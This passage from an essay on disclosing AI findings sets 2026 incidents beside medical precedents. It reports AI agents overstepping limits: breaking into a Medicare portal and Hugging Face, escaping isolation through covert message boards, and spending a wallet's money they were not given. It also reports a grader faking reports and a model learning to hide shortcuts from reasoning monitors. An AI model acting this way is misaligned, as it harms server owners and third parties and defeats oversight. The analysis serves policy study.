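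Kapoor and colleagues also object to how people estimate the danger. They ask for the marginal risk, which is how much more harm people could do with an open model than with what they already have. A search engine, a textbook or a closed model might give the same harmful help. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists their method's six steps. Applying them to the PaperCut attacks shows what such an assessment needs.

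| Step | The PaperCut attacks |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | A criminal uses AI agents to exploit flaws that a company has just patched |
| Estimate the risk without open models | Attackers could already write exploits by hand, and could try to get past a closed model's safeguards |
| Identify existing defenses | The patch, and firewalls, at least one of which worked |
| Show the added risk | The open model was fast and sufficient, but nobody knows how the attacker would have done without it |
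| Judge how hard the added risk is to defend against | Hard, where each organization has to update its own server within days |
| State the uncertainties | One campaign, and no information on the attacker's other options |

The fourth step is the difficult one to fill in because it requires comparing similar attackers with and without an open model. Researchers can do this in a laboratory by giving volunteers the same task and different tools, but they cannot repeat a real crime to see what would have happened without the model.

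Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuse was insufficient to establish the added risk from open models. They also thought that some disagreements arose because researchers studied different parts of the problem under different assumptions. Their criticism was fair in early 2024, but it did not show that open models are safe, although people can easily read it that way. Judging models by their added risk also leaves open who must supply missing evidence. Many releases would have to wait if developers had to show that the added risk is small. If critics instead had to show that it is large, developers could release almost anything new, because evidence of misuse appears only after people have had a model for a while.

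The standard also conflicts with Shevlane and Dafoe's rule that researchers should ignore what others have published or are about to publish. If ten models were released one after another, and each let attackers do 10% more damage than the one before, each might pass because it adds only a little to what is already available. But after the tenth, attackers could do about 2.6 times as much damage as at the start. Testing each release separately would miss this total increase, which is why Shevlane and Dafoe consider the whole field.

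Yet their rule can lead a university to withhold a model when an equally capable one is already free to download, which protects nobody and loses the benefits of sharing it. Kapoor and colleagues' standard gives the better answer in that case. It offers the least justification for release to a company at the frontier, which has no equivalent model to cite because its own is the first. Once released, that model also becomes part of what later developers can call already available.

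## Which AI findings do harm by being kept back?

Publishing an AI finding can help attackers, but keeping it back can leave people exposed to a danger they could have reduced. An AI finding is comparable to the steroid result of 1990 only if someone outside the company could act on it, for example by fixing a security flaw in a server, changing how they train a model, or getting help for a relative. The clearest examples in 2026 were incidents in which companies' own models broke into other people's computers.

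### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI model broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as an agent, meaning that it carried out a long task by itself using software tools. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then turned to the Medicare site. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model accessed both public and non-public files there.

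Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released to the Australian parliament, to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching through billions of training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, to explain that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed it for a day and a half. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. The government had told the public by 24 September.

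The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for the first 54 days. For the other 29, its security team knew of a working way into a government server, but the people who ran the server did not. Services Australia was already repairing and strengthening the system by the Monday after it saw the email, and it could have started four weeks earlier. This is the closest AI counterpart to a trial result that doctors could have used before a journal published it.

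The harm was much smaller, though. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or personal information, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. The danger during those four weeks was that someone else would find the same vulnerability, but no one is known to have done so.

The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). But his government took another two weeks to tell the public, and its staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. OpenAI could have telephoned, since sending a notice did not mean that anyone had read it, as with NIAID's letters to doctors in 1990.

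### Hugging Face and the other incidents

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began in July during a test of AI agents' hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they left each other messages in Artifactory, a system that supplied them with software, and used flaws in it to reach the internet. By 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

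Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI began investigating after an alert on 19 July, learned of its models' role the next day, and told the public about a day later, on 21 July. Three days after that, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cybersecurity and intelligence agency, issued a notice about the incident for businesses and government, so at least one defender used the news quickly.

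Some people at OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May an internal team observed an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory, but the leaders who dealt with the crash did not realize that the board existed or understand what it meant. They fixed some of the flaws and restarted the tests, and within days the agents had built a new board. One team needed to give another team in the same company the information that might have prevented the attack. A publication rule would have helped only by making someone write that information down and explain it.

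| Incident | Event | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | 10 September | By 24 September |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face found the intrusion itself; OpenAI notified it of its role by 21 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI), 26 August (detailed reports) |
| Four break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models | During cybersecurity tests | — | 30 July to 9 September |
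| 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page | Mostly May and June | Varies | By 16 October |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the company's models believed they were in a simulation because the testers had told them so. In fact, a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and one model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to hide what they had done. Anyone who downloads software from that repository had an obvious reason to want the news quickly. The table shows when Anthropic disclosed its findings, but not how long it had known.

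The delays are clearer in OpenAI's 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most of them happened in May or June and that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. The four cases OpenAI added in mid-October all dated from June, and it learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent some of the money to finish a task. OpenAI discovered this in September, so it could not have told the wallet's owner for more than two months. Much of the delay therefore came before OpenAI knew about the incidents, and a disclosure deadline could not have shortened that part.

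OpenAI had less excuse for not disclosing a case involving a German wiki. In early September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had not disclosed the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". But how often such episodes happen is also a finding. Reuters later counted ten more websites that the agents had used to communicate, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. A website owner who knew in July that agents were using sites this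 way could have looked for odd posts and blocked them.

These counts include only what companies found and chose to publish. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warns that there could be much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

### Safety results that other developers can use

Some findings are useful mainly to the small number of companies that train the most capable models. In October 2026 Google published one in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, usually with the help of another model, to catch cheating. In one training run, Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to this written reasoning. This made the reasoning a worse guide to the model's behavior. The model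 discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Another company could easily make this mistake without noticing, because the usual check would show less cheating. After reading Google's result, it could look for the same error in its own training that same week. The result is also of little use to criminals, because they can't retrain Google's model. If Google had kept the result back, users of other companies' models would have been at risk, because they would have relied on monitoring that had stopped working.

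OpenAI had already published evidence for the underlying idea in March 2025. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* reported that models penalized for thinking about cheating learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. Google already avoided such penalties deliberately, and cited the accident as an example of why. Early publication can therefore shape a field's practice, but it cannot stop an engineer from applying a setting to the wrong text. Google's account adds evidence from training a real product and a warning about how the error can happen.

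OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack also has practical lessons for other companies. The test, called ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of them. About 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up on a task, and some tried increasingly risky ways to finish it. Another developer running the same test could remove the tasks that seem impossible, or give agents an acceptable way to stop.

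Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on another likely cause, which is that an automated grader rewards cheating it fails to detect, making the model more likely to cheat again. In the hospital data case, OpenAI's grader marked some of the agent's responses correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the break-in as a problem.

Nobody has measured how much harm companies do by keeping findings like these to themselves. A lesson about faulty training is probably more useful to rivals if they hear it before their next training run, but no published case shows a company repeating a mistake because another had stayed silent. Companies also have a commercial reason to stay silent, since a useful account of what went wrong in training reveals something about how they train.

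### Users in mental distress

Health findings are the closest in subject to the AIDS case, and AI companies hold some that nobody else could produce. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs that they might be planning or intending suicide. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

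The figures do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. With that many users, many will have already been ill, and some of them may find it helpful. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so small changes in method could change the figures a lot. But doctors and families could use even rough figures. A psychiatrist who knows that thousands of people in psychosis talk to a chatbot every week has a reason to ask a new patient about chatbot use.

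The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025) reports that OpenAI's leaders received a wave of strange emails in March 2025 from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human had. The next month, staff who tried out an update thought it was too eager to agree with users. OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it within days. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital, and three died.

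About seven months passed between those emails and the published estimates. OpenAI needed some of that time to work out how to recognize these conversations before it could count them, so not all of it was a delay in publication. The staff's doubts about the April update are a better example of a finding users could have acted on, although the obvious remedy was to hold back the update rather than publish the doubts.

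Several families have sued, alleging that relatives harmed or killed themselves after using ChatGPT, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). These allegations are about what the product did to its users. To show that late publication caused a death, a family would need to prove that OpenAI had a specific finding, that it could have released it sooner, and that someone would then have acted differently. None of these incident reports, newspaper investigations or lawsuits documents a death caused by a delay in publishing an AI finding.

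### The Swedish mammography trial

Trials of medical AI allow a closer comparison with the HIV trials, because they test for a benefit and their results have known dates. The largest trial on breast cancer screening randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal. In the other, software first estimated the risk of cancer, and most low-risk mammograms then went to one radiologist instead of two.

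Researchers finished enrolling women in a trial of AI-supported mammography screening in December 2022. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång and colleagues) reported interim results in August 2023. AI had cut the number of readings by 44% and found at least as many cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues) reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not raise more false alarms.

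Most of the three years between the end of enrollment and the full results was necessary. The main question was whether AI would reduce the number of cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings, when a woman has found a lump or developed other symptoms. The researchers had to wait two years after the last woman's mammogram to count these cancers. They were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. The analysis and the journal's review then took about 13 more months.

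Those 13 months may have done some harm, since a clinic that was waiting for the full results would have missed some cancers that AI could have caught. But the formula for the harm from delay requires a fall in mortality, and the trial did not report whether fewer women died of breast cancer. Finding a tumor earlier sometimes saves a life, but it sometimes leads to treatment for a tumor that would never have caused trouble. Clinics had also learned most of what they needed to know about workload from the interim paper two and a half years before. Unlike American doctors who heard about early AZT in 1989, they had a published paper to read and could see that the longer-term question was still open.

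### Reporting deadlines

Legislators have begun to set deadlines for AI companies to report serious incidents.

| Rule | When the clock starts | Deadline | Who must hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour rule an authority such as the police |
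| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | The developer determines that a safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | The state |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter has applied since August 2025 | The company becomes aware of the incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |

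The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires them to report serious incidents. OpenAI has signed the whole code. It has also said that there was no clear standard for reporting misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that an AI's developers did not intend or authorize. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI's signing of the code undercuts that statement.

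These rules probably do not cover most of the incidents of 2026. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident as examples of severe harm. California's law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A critic quoted by Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, thought that American transparency laws would not have applied to the wiki case. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the EU's AI Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks,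 Euronews reports* (October 2026).

Even if the rules did apply, they would often inform the wrong people. Suppose the Medicare breach had counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code. OpenAI knew about it by 12 August, so its report would have been due by 17 August, more than three weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to European officials, who do not run the Australian server. These deadlines are for informing governments, which may keep what they learn confidential. The deadlines also run from when a company discovers or recognizes an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly can comply without reporting the incidents it misses.

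In September 2026, OpenAI promised to report misalignment publicly in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it published with six incident reports. Any employee can now flag a suspected case. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. It can meet such a target. One of its automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports on an evaluation on 6 October, and the case was on the company's disclosure page by 16 October. But complex cases involving third parties go on a slower track with no fixed limit, and these are the cases that people outside the company are most likely to need to know about.

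### Why companies wait

Some of the reasons companies give for waiting are good. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes an investigation, but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details.

An investigation takes time because the records are enormous. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. The investigators had to use AI agents for much of the reading, and these were often unreliable. The investigators first thought that a word that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of a project,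 and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. A full account published in the first week would have contained mistakes like this.

But the public did not need a full account in the first week. METR suggests that narrower first investigations could establish the basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI did roughly this when it admitted its role on July 21 and published the details five weeks later.

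An unpatched system is a good reason not to tell the public and to tell the system's owner faster. Under its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, OpenAI already reports flaws in other people's software privately to the maker. By 8 July, three days after opening an incident, it had told the maker of Artifactory about a flaw its agents had exploited. The Australian government waited at least 29 days for a similar email.

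False alarms also do harm. A search of billions of runs will find many that look alarming but are harmless, and public warnings about them could frighten people or make the important cases harder to notice. The 2018 warning about dolutegravir led to harmful restrictions, but a server's owner who receives a short notice that a model has entered it only has to check the server. OpenAI now says that, under its framework, it leans toward disclosing incidents even when their significance is uncertain.

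Legal duties are harder to assess from outside, because companies rarely explain which duty kept them from disclosing particular information. In the wiki case, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the legal team had not discouraged an investigation. The Next Web reports that the company treated the episode as a research finding, but handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident because another company had suffered the consequences. The distinction is real, but the people who ran the wiki might have classified the episode differently.

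### Who may speak

The company involved usually decides when an AI incident becomes public, so it matters whether its employees and outside investigators can speak without permission. OpenAI chose the dates METR's investigators could examine, excluded its own handling of the incident, and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also says it knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions. METR stands by its findings, but an investigator who depends on being invited back is less independent than a trial's monitoring board.

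On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement over safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

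Both sides have an interest in their version, and their statements do not show what information METR received or whether the researchers had permission to share it. Safety staff can break rules that protect a company's legitimate secrets. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct, alongside leaks to the media. The dismissals therefore do not prove that OpenAI punished anyone for warning about a danger.

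They could still make other employees slower to speak. Medical researchers were similarly unsure what the Ingelfinger rule allowed, but they risked losing a journal article, and an OpenAI employee who is unsure how much they may tell an outside evaluator has more to lose. The company's new framework lets staff who disagree with a decision not to disclose an incident appeal to senior leaders within the company. California's law protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not list outside evaluators such as METR.

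## Where does the complaint fail for AI, and where does it hold?

All three premises of the complaint against science by press conference were true of cold fusion, but they are seldom all true of AI results. Some of the most publicized AI results in 2026 were mathematical proofs that a computer had already checked, while others were claims that nobody outside the company making them could test.

### Unchecked claims are often false

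In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991. Waves can focus very sharply, and the conjecture is that the most extreme focusing must be brief. According to *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026), a report on a Chinese science news site, a model produced the proof on 18 October, and OpenAI had a version in Lean the next day. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. A small program accepts a proof only if every step follows logically from what came before, so it cannot accept a step just because it looks routine, as a tired referee might.

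OpenAI then asked outside experts how to release the result. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (杨, 2026) reports that, on their advice, the company posted both versions in a public repository. It announced the proof on 26 October, eight days after the model found it. Mathematics journals often take a year or more to review a long paper. No journal had reviewed the proof, but the premise that unchecked claims are often false does not apply here. The proof had already passed a stricter test of its logic than most referees could give, and anyone with a computer could rerun that test.

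A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the theorem someone typed in, not that this theorem matches the one announced. This limitation mattered for another result OpenAI announced the same day, a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists have long used theories of this type to describe the force that holds atomic nuclei together, but nobody had proved that their mathematics makes sense in four dimensions. Five physicists, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, wanted to examine the proof first, and OpenAI withheld it on their advice.

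Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The physicists wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed, so OpenAI's claim was right, but Lean alone could not have shown that. They also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it relied on.

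A valid proof of the right theorem may still teach people little. Henry Yuen, an expert on one of the results OpenAI released in August 2026, complained that the paper buried its main idea among routine preliminaries. "Yes, there's a Lean proof," he writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. "But that doesn't give me any understanding." OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* accepts part of this criticism and calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data". But the criticism is a reason to explain a proof after publishing it, since mathematicians can't work out what a proof means while a company keeps it to itself.

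OpenAI's largest release, on 6 October, covered 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of them as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Withdrawing fewer than 1% of the results does not suggest that most were wrong, but four days is very little time to read hundreds of papers, and more than half had no complete machine check.

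A correct proof can also answer a question that someone settled long ago. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website listing the hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. He deleted the post after Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found the answers in existing papers.

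The search was useful, since Bloom had not known about those papers, but Weil had presented it as discovery. Lean would not have caught the mistake, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not whether the result is new. People who knew the subject caught it almost at once because Weil had made a specific claim about a public list. OpenAI was more careful in May 2026, when a model solved an Erdős problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It could report that outside mathematicians had checked the proof and written a companion paper explaining it.

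Announcements like these also make claims about the model, which a proof checker can't test. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, had such claims in mind when he wrote that the October release "would never pass peer review". In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) objects that OpenAI had not released the model or described its procedure, and that readers knew nothing about the model's failure rate. The last point is too strong. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company published statistics on the problems it had attempted, along with summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results.

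The model tried about 4,000 problems and produced claimed results on roughly 9% of them. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. Both figures could be right, since the two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty. But a reader who had seen only the earlier announcement would have had a very different idea of how often the model succeeds.

The complaint holds most clearly when a company announces a result and releases nothing that would let others test it. On 21 September, OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, but mathematicians had to wait 15 days for the papers. Outsiders may wait longer for evidence from a model's safety tests, or never see it. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its equivalent of a system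 card. A spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but Fortune (2025) found a week later that Google still had not published the card.

People could at least test Gemini 2.5 Pro themselves. They can't test a model that a company keeps internal, whether the company says it is safe or too dangerous to release. Physicists could attempt the Utah experiment themselves, but nobody outside a company can rebuild its frontier model from a blog post.

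### Publicity serves the announcer

Mathematicians were already making this part of the complaint before OpenAI's large releases. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, objects to press releases and blog posts that seek publicity on "market timelines" before mathematicians can evaluate the work. It adds that companies misleadingly use success on particular mathematical tasks as evidence that their products can reason well in general. This describes the commercial motive fairly, since a company that sells a general-purpose model gains far more from a reputation for solving hard problems than from a theorem itself.

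The mathematicians who advise OpenAI also worry about marketing, but they draw a different conclusion about timing. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) comes from AGMAI, an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, which asked mathematicians how companies should release such results and received more than 600 replies. The group wants AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. If they continue, it wants them to release significant results "as soon as possible", with the prompts, the cost, and the number of similar problems the model failed to solve. It wants both less publicity and faster disclosure, although the phrase "science by press conference" implies that these conflict.

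Some mathematicians rejected the October release outright. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called it "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship. But a company that publishes purely to show off can still be right about a theorem, and its motive should matter less when readers can check the proof without trusting the company.

Competition for credit can bring an announcement forward, as it did in Utah. One of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems is whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began working on this problem on 1 September 2026, after its researchers heard rumors that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. The company used roughly 10,000 AI agents, spent millions of dollars,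 and announced a solution on 8 September.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had been doing closely related work. Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had learned of a promising direction from them and then raced ahead, and whether private material from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had played a part. He also said Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because of Alpöge's employer. Bubeck allegedly answered, "Why would you ruin your career?" when Buckmaster threatened to make this public.

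OpenAI said it had not looked at either researcher's data while working on the proof. It thought anonymized data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but could not rule this out. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the two approaches appeared different. Whether OpenAI borrowed anything is in dispute, but Altman agrees that a rumor about a competitor set off the effort.

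A computer has checked OpenAI's proof, so the company's hurry, unlike the hurry in Utah, did not produce a false result. It did damage credit and trust. A mathematician who thinks a rumor could bring 10,000 agents onto the same problem has good reason to tell fewer colleagues about unfinished work and to avoid using the company's tools for it. A race can therefore bring the final announcement forward while making researchers more secretive about the work leading up to it.

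Withholding research can also benefit a company, which the complaint leaves out. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The Financial Times article, as excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and reports that researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine DeepMind releasing the "transformer papers", the work behind most of today's language models, now.

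A six-month hold on a new training method mostly hurts rivals, and many companies protect their inventions this way. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports a more troubling claim from researchers, that DeepMind also held back work in which Google's own models performed worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Both would have been useful to people choosing between these products. The evidence is a newspaper's account of what a few mostly unnamed scientists said, so we can't tell from it how many papers DeepMind held back or for how long. Google has also published at least one unflattering result since then, its October 2026 account of the training accident that taught a model to hide its shortcuts.

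Journals have also gained from delay. In 2007 the *British Journal of Cancer* waited almost a month after accepting a paper that linked grapefruit to breast cancer before telling reporters about it. Ward (2007) argued in *We ought to get all findings out fast* that such delays after peer review partly served the journals' marketing, which aims to get their names into news stories.

If AI companies can profit both from publicizing flattering results and from withholding embarrassing ones, requiring them to wait for peer review would restrain only the first motive. It would also give them a respectable excuse to delay the embarrassing ones. Good news could then be published sooner than bad, as happened in HIV research.

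### Waiting costs little

How much harm a review delay does depends partly on how fast the subject of the paper changes. A drug stays the same while its trial results are under review, but a company may replace an AI model before a paper about it is published.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Submission deadline to decisions at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference (15 May to 18 September 2025) | 126 days |
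| Average time from receipt to publication at the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, around 1990 | 174 days |
| Major releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, as of June 2026 | Almost monthly |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna to GPT-6.1 Terra (September to October 2026) | About 5 weeks |
| GPT-5 to the first GPT-6 models | About a year |

The monthly pace of releases comes from Louie in *TAI #205*, an industry newsletter. Willison (2026), a software developer, noted in a blog post that GPT-6.1 Terra arrived in late October. At that pace, researchers who submit a paper about a model's weakness to a conference would get a decision after three or four more releases. By the time they presented it, many users would have switched to newer models.

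This comparison can mislead, because a new model often shares its predecessor's weaknesses, so a late paper may still describe a problem that people have. Review takes only about a third of the time between GPT-5 and GPT-6. Because most AI researchers post preprints, the delay would do real harm only if someone enforced a rule like Ingelfinger's, or if a company withheld its results until a conference accepted its paper.

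Delaying most of the mathematical results would have done the public very little harm. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas who followed the October release closely, says he knows of no direct practical implications of any of the results, though he expects some once people understand the ideas. Nobody's health depended on the Yang–Mills proof, so the physicists could reasonably take a few weeks to check it. On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues were still comparing its formal definitions with the standard ones.

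Such delays do harm researchers, though. OpenAI's system had also disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slowly any computer program must solve certain logic puzzles. Hundreds of papers rely on that assumption, according to 张's report, and researchers could keep building on it while the disproof stayed private. OpenAI released the disproof ten days after finding it. The Yang–Mills proof took longer to release, and *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reported on 5 November that mathematicians were pressing the committee to publish.

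On 25 November, 30 days after the announcement, Douglas and colleagues released all the material they still held and marked each item as unassessed. They still thought a short, fixed hold was worthwhile, because readers would get a proof with an account of what it established. But they concluded that a group should not set the policy it applies, and that physicists had not yet discussed one. Waiting had improved the check but also left the public with an announcement that almost nobody could examine, which is what the complaint is meant to prevent.

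Mathematical results are the easiest in AI to check quickly, and delaying them usually does the least harm. A warning about a training fault or a break-in by an AI agent is harder for outsiders to verify, but another developer or a server's owner may need it this week.

### Peer review does not check for danger

Even where the complaint holds, its remedy, peer review, does not address true results that help attackers. Reviewers check whether a result is sound, not whether it is dangerous, and the papers they accept are published in full.

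Suppose researchers find a set of prompts that gets an AI model to turn almost any security patch into a working attack, and they submit a paper on it to a conference. The reviewers want to know whether the method works, on how many patches, and how it compares with older methods. If the evidence is thin, they ask for more tests. They may also ask for the exact prompts and code so that others can repeat the work. These requests are good scientific practice, but each makes the paper more useful to an attacker. If the method works, the reviewers accept the paper and the conference publishes it in full, so the only dangerous papers they stop are those whose methods would have failed anyway.

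The months of review do little to help defenders prepare. Reviewers promise to keep papers confidential, so they don't warn anyone, and the authors have often posted a preprint already. If the authors warn a software maker themselves, the time needed for a repair doesn't depend on when a conference makes its decisions.

The Yang–Mills committee's check was careful and effective, but it did not address this problem. Its members found a gap in the formal theorem and missing credit in the paper, both of which a machine had overlooked, and then released everything. Releasing everything was sensible for a theorem about the existence of a physical theory, but it would have been reckless for the weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 while withholding the methods.

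### Could reviewers judge danger?

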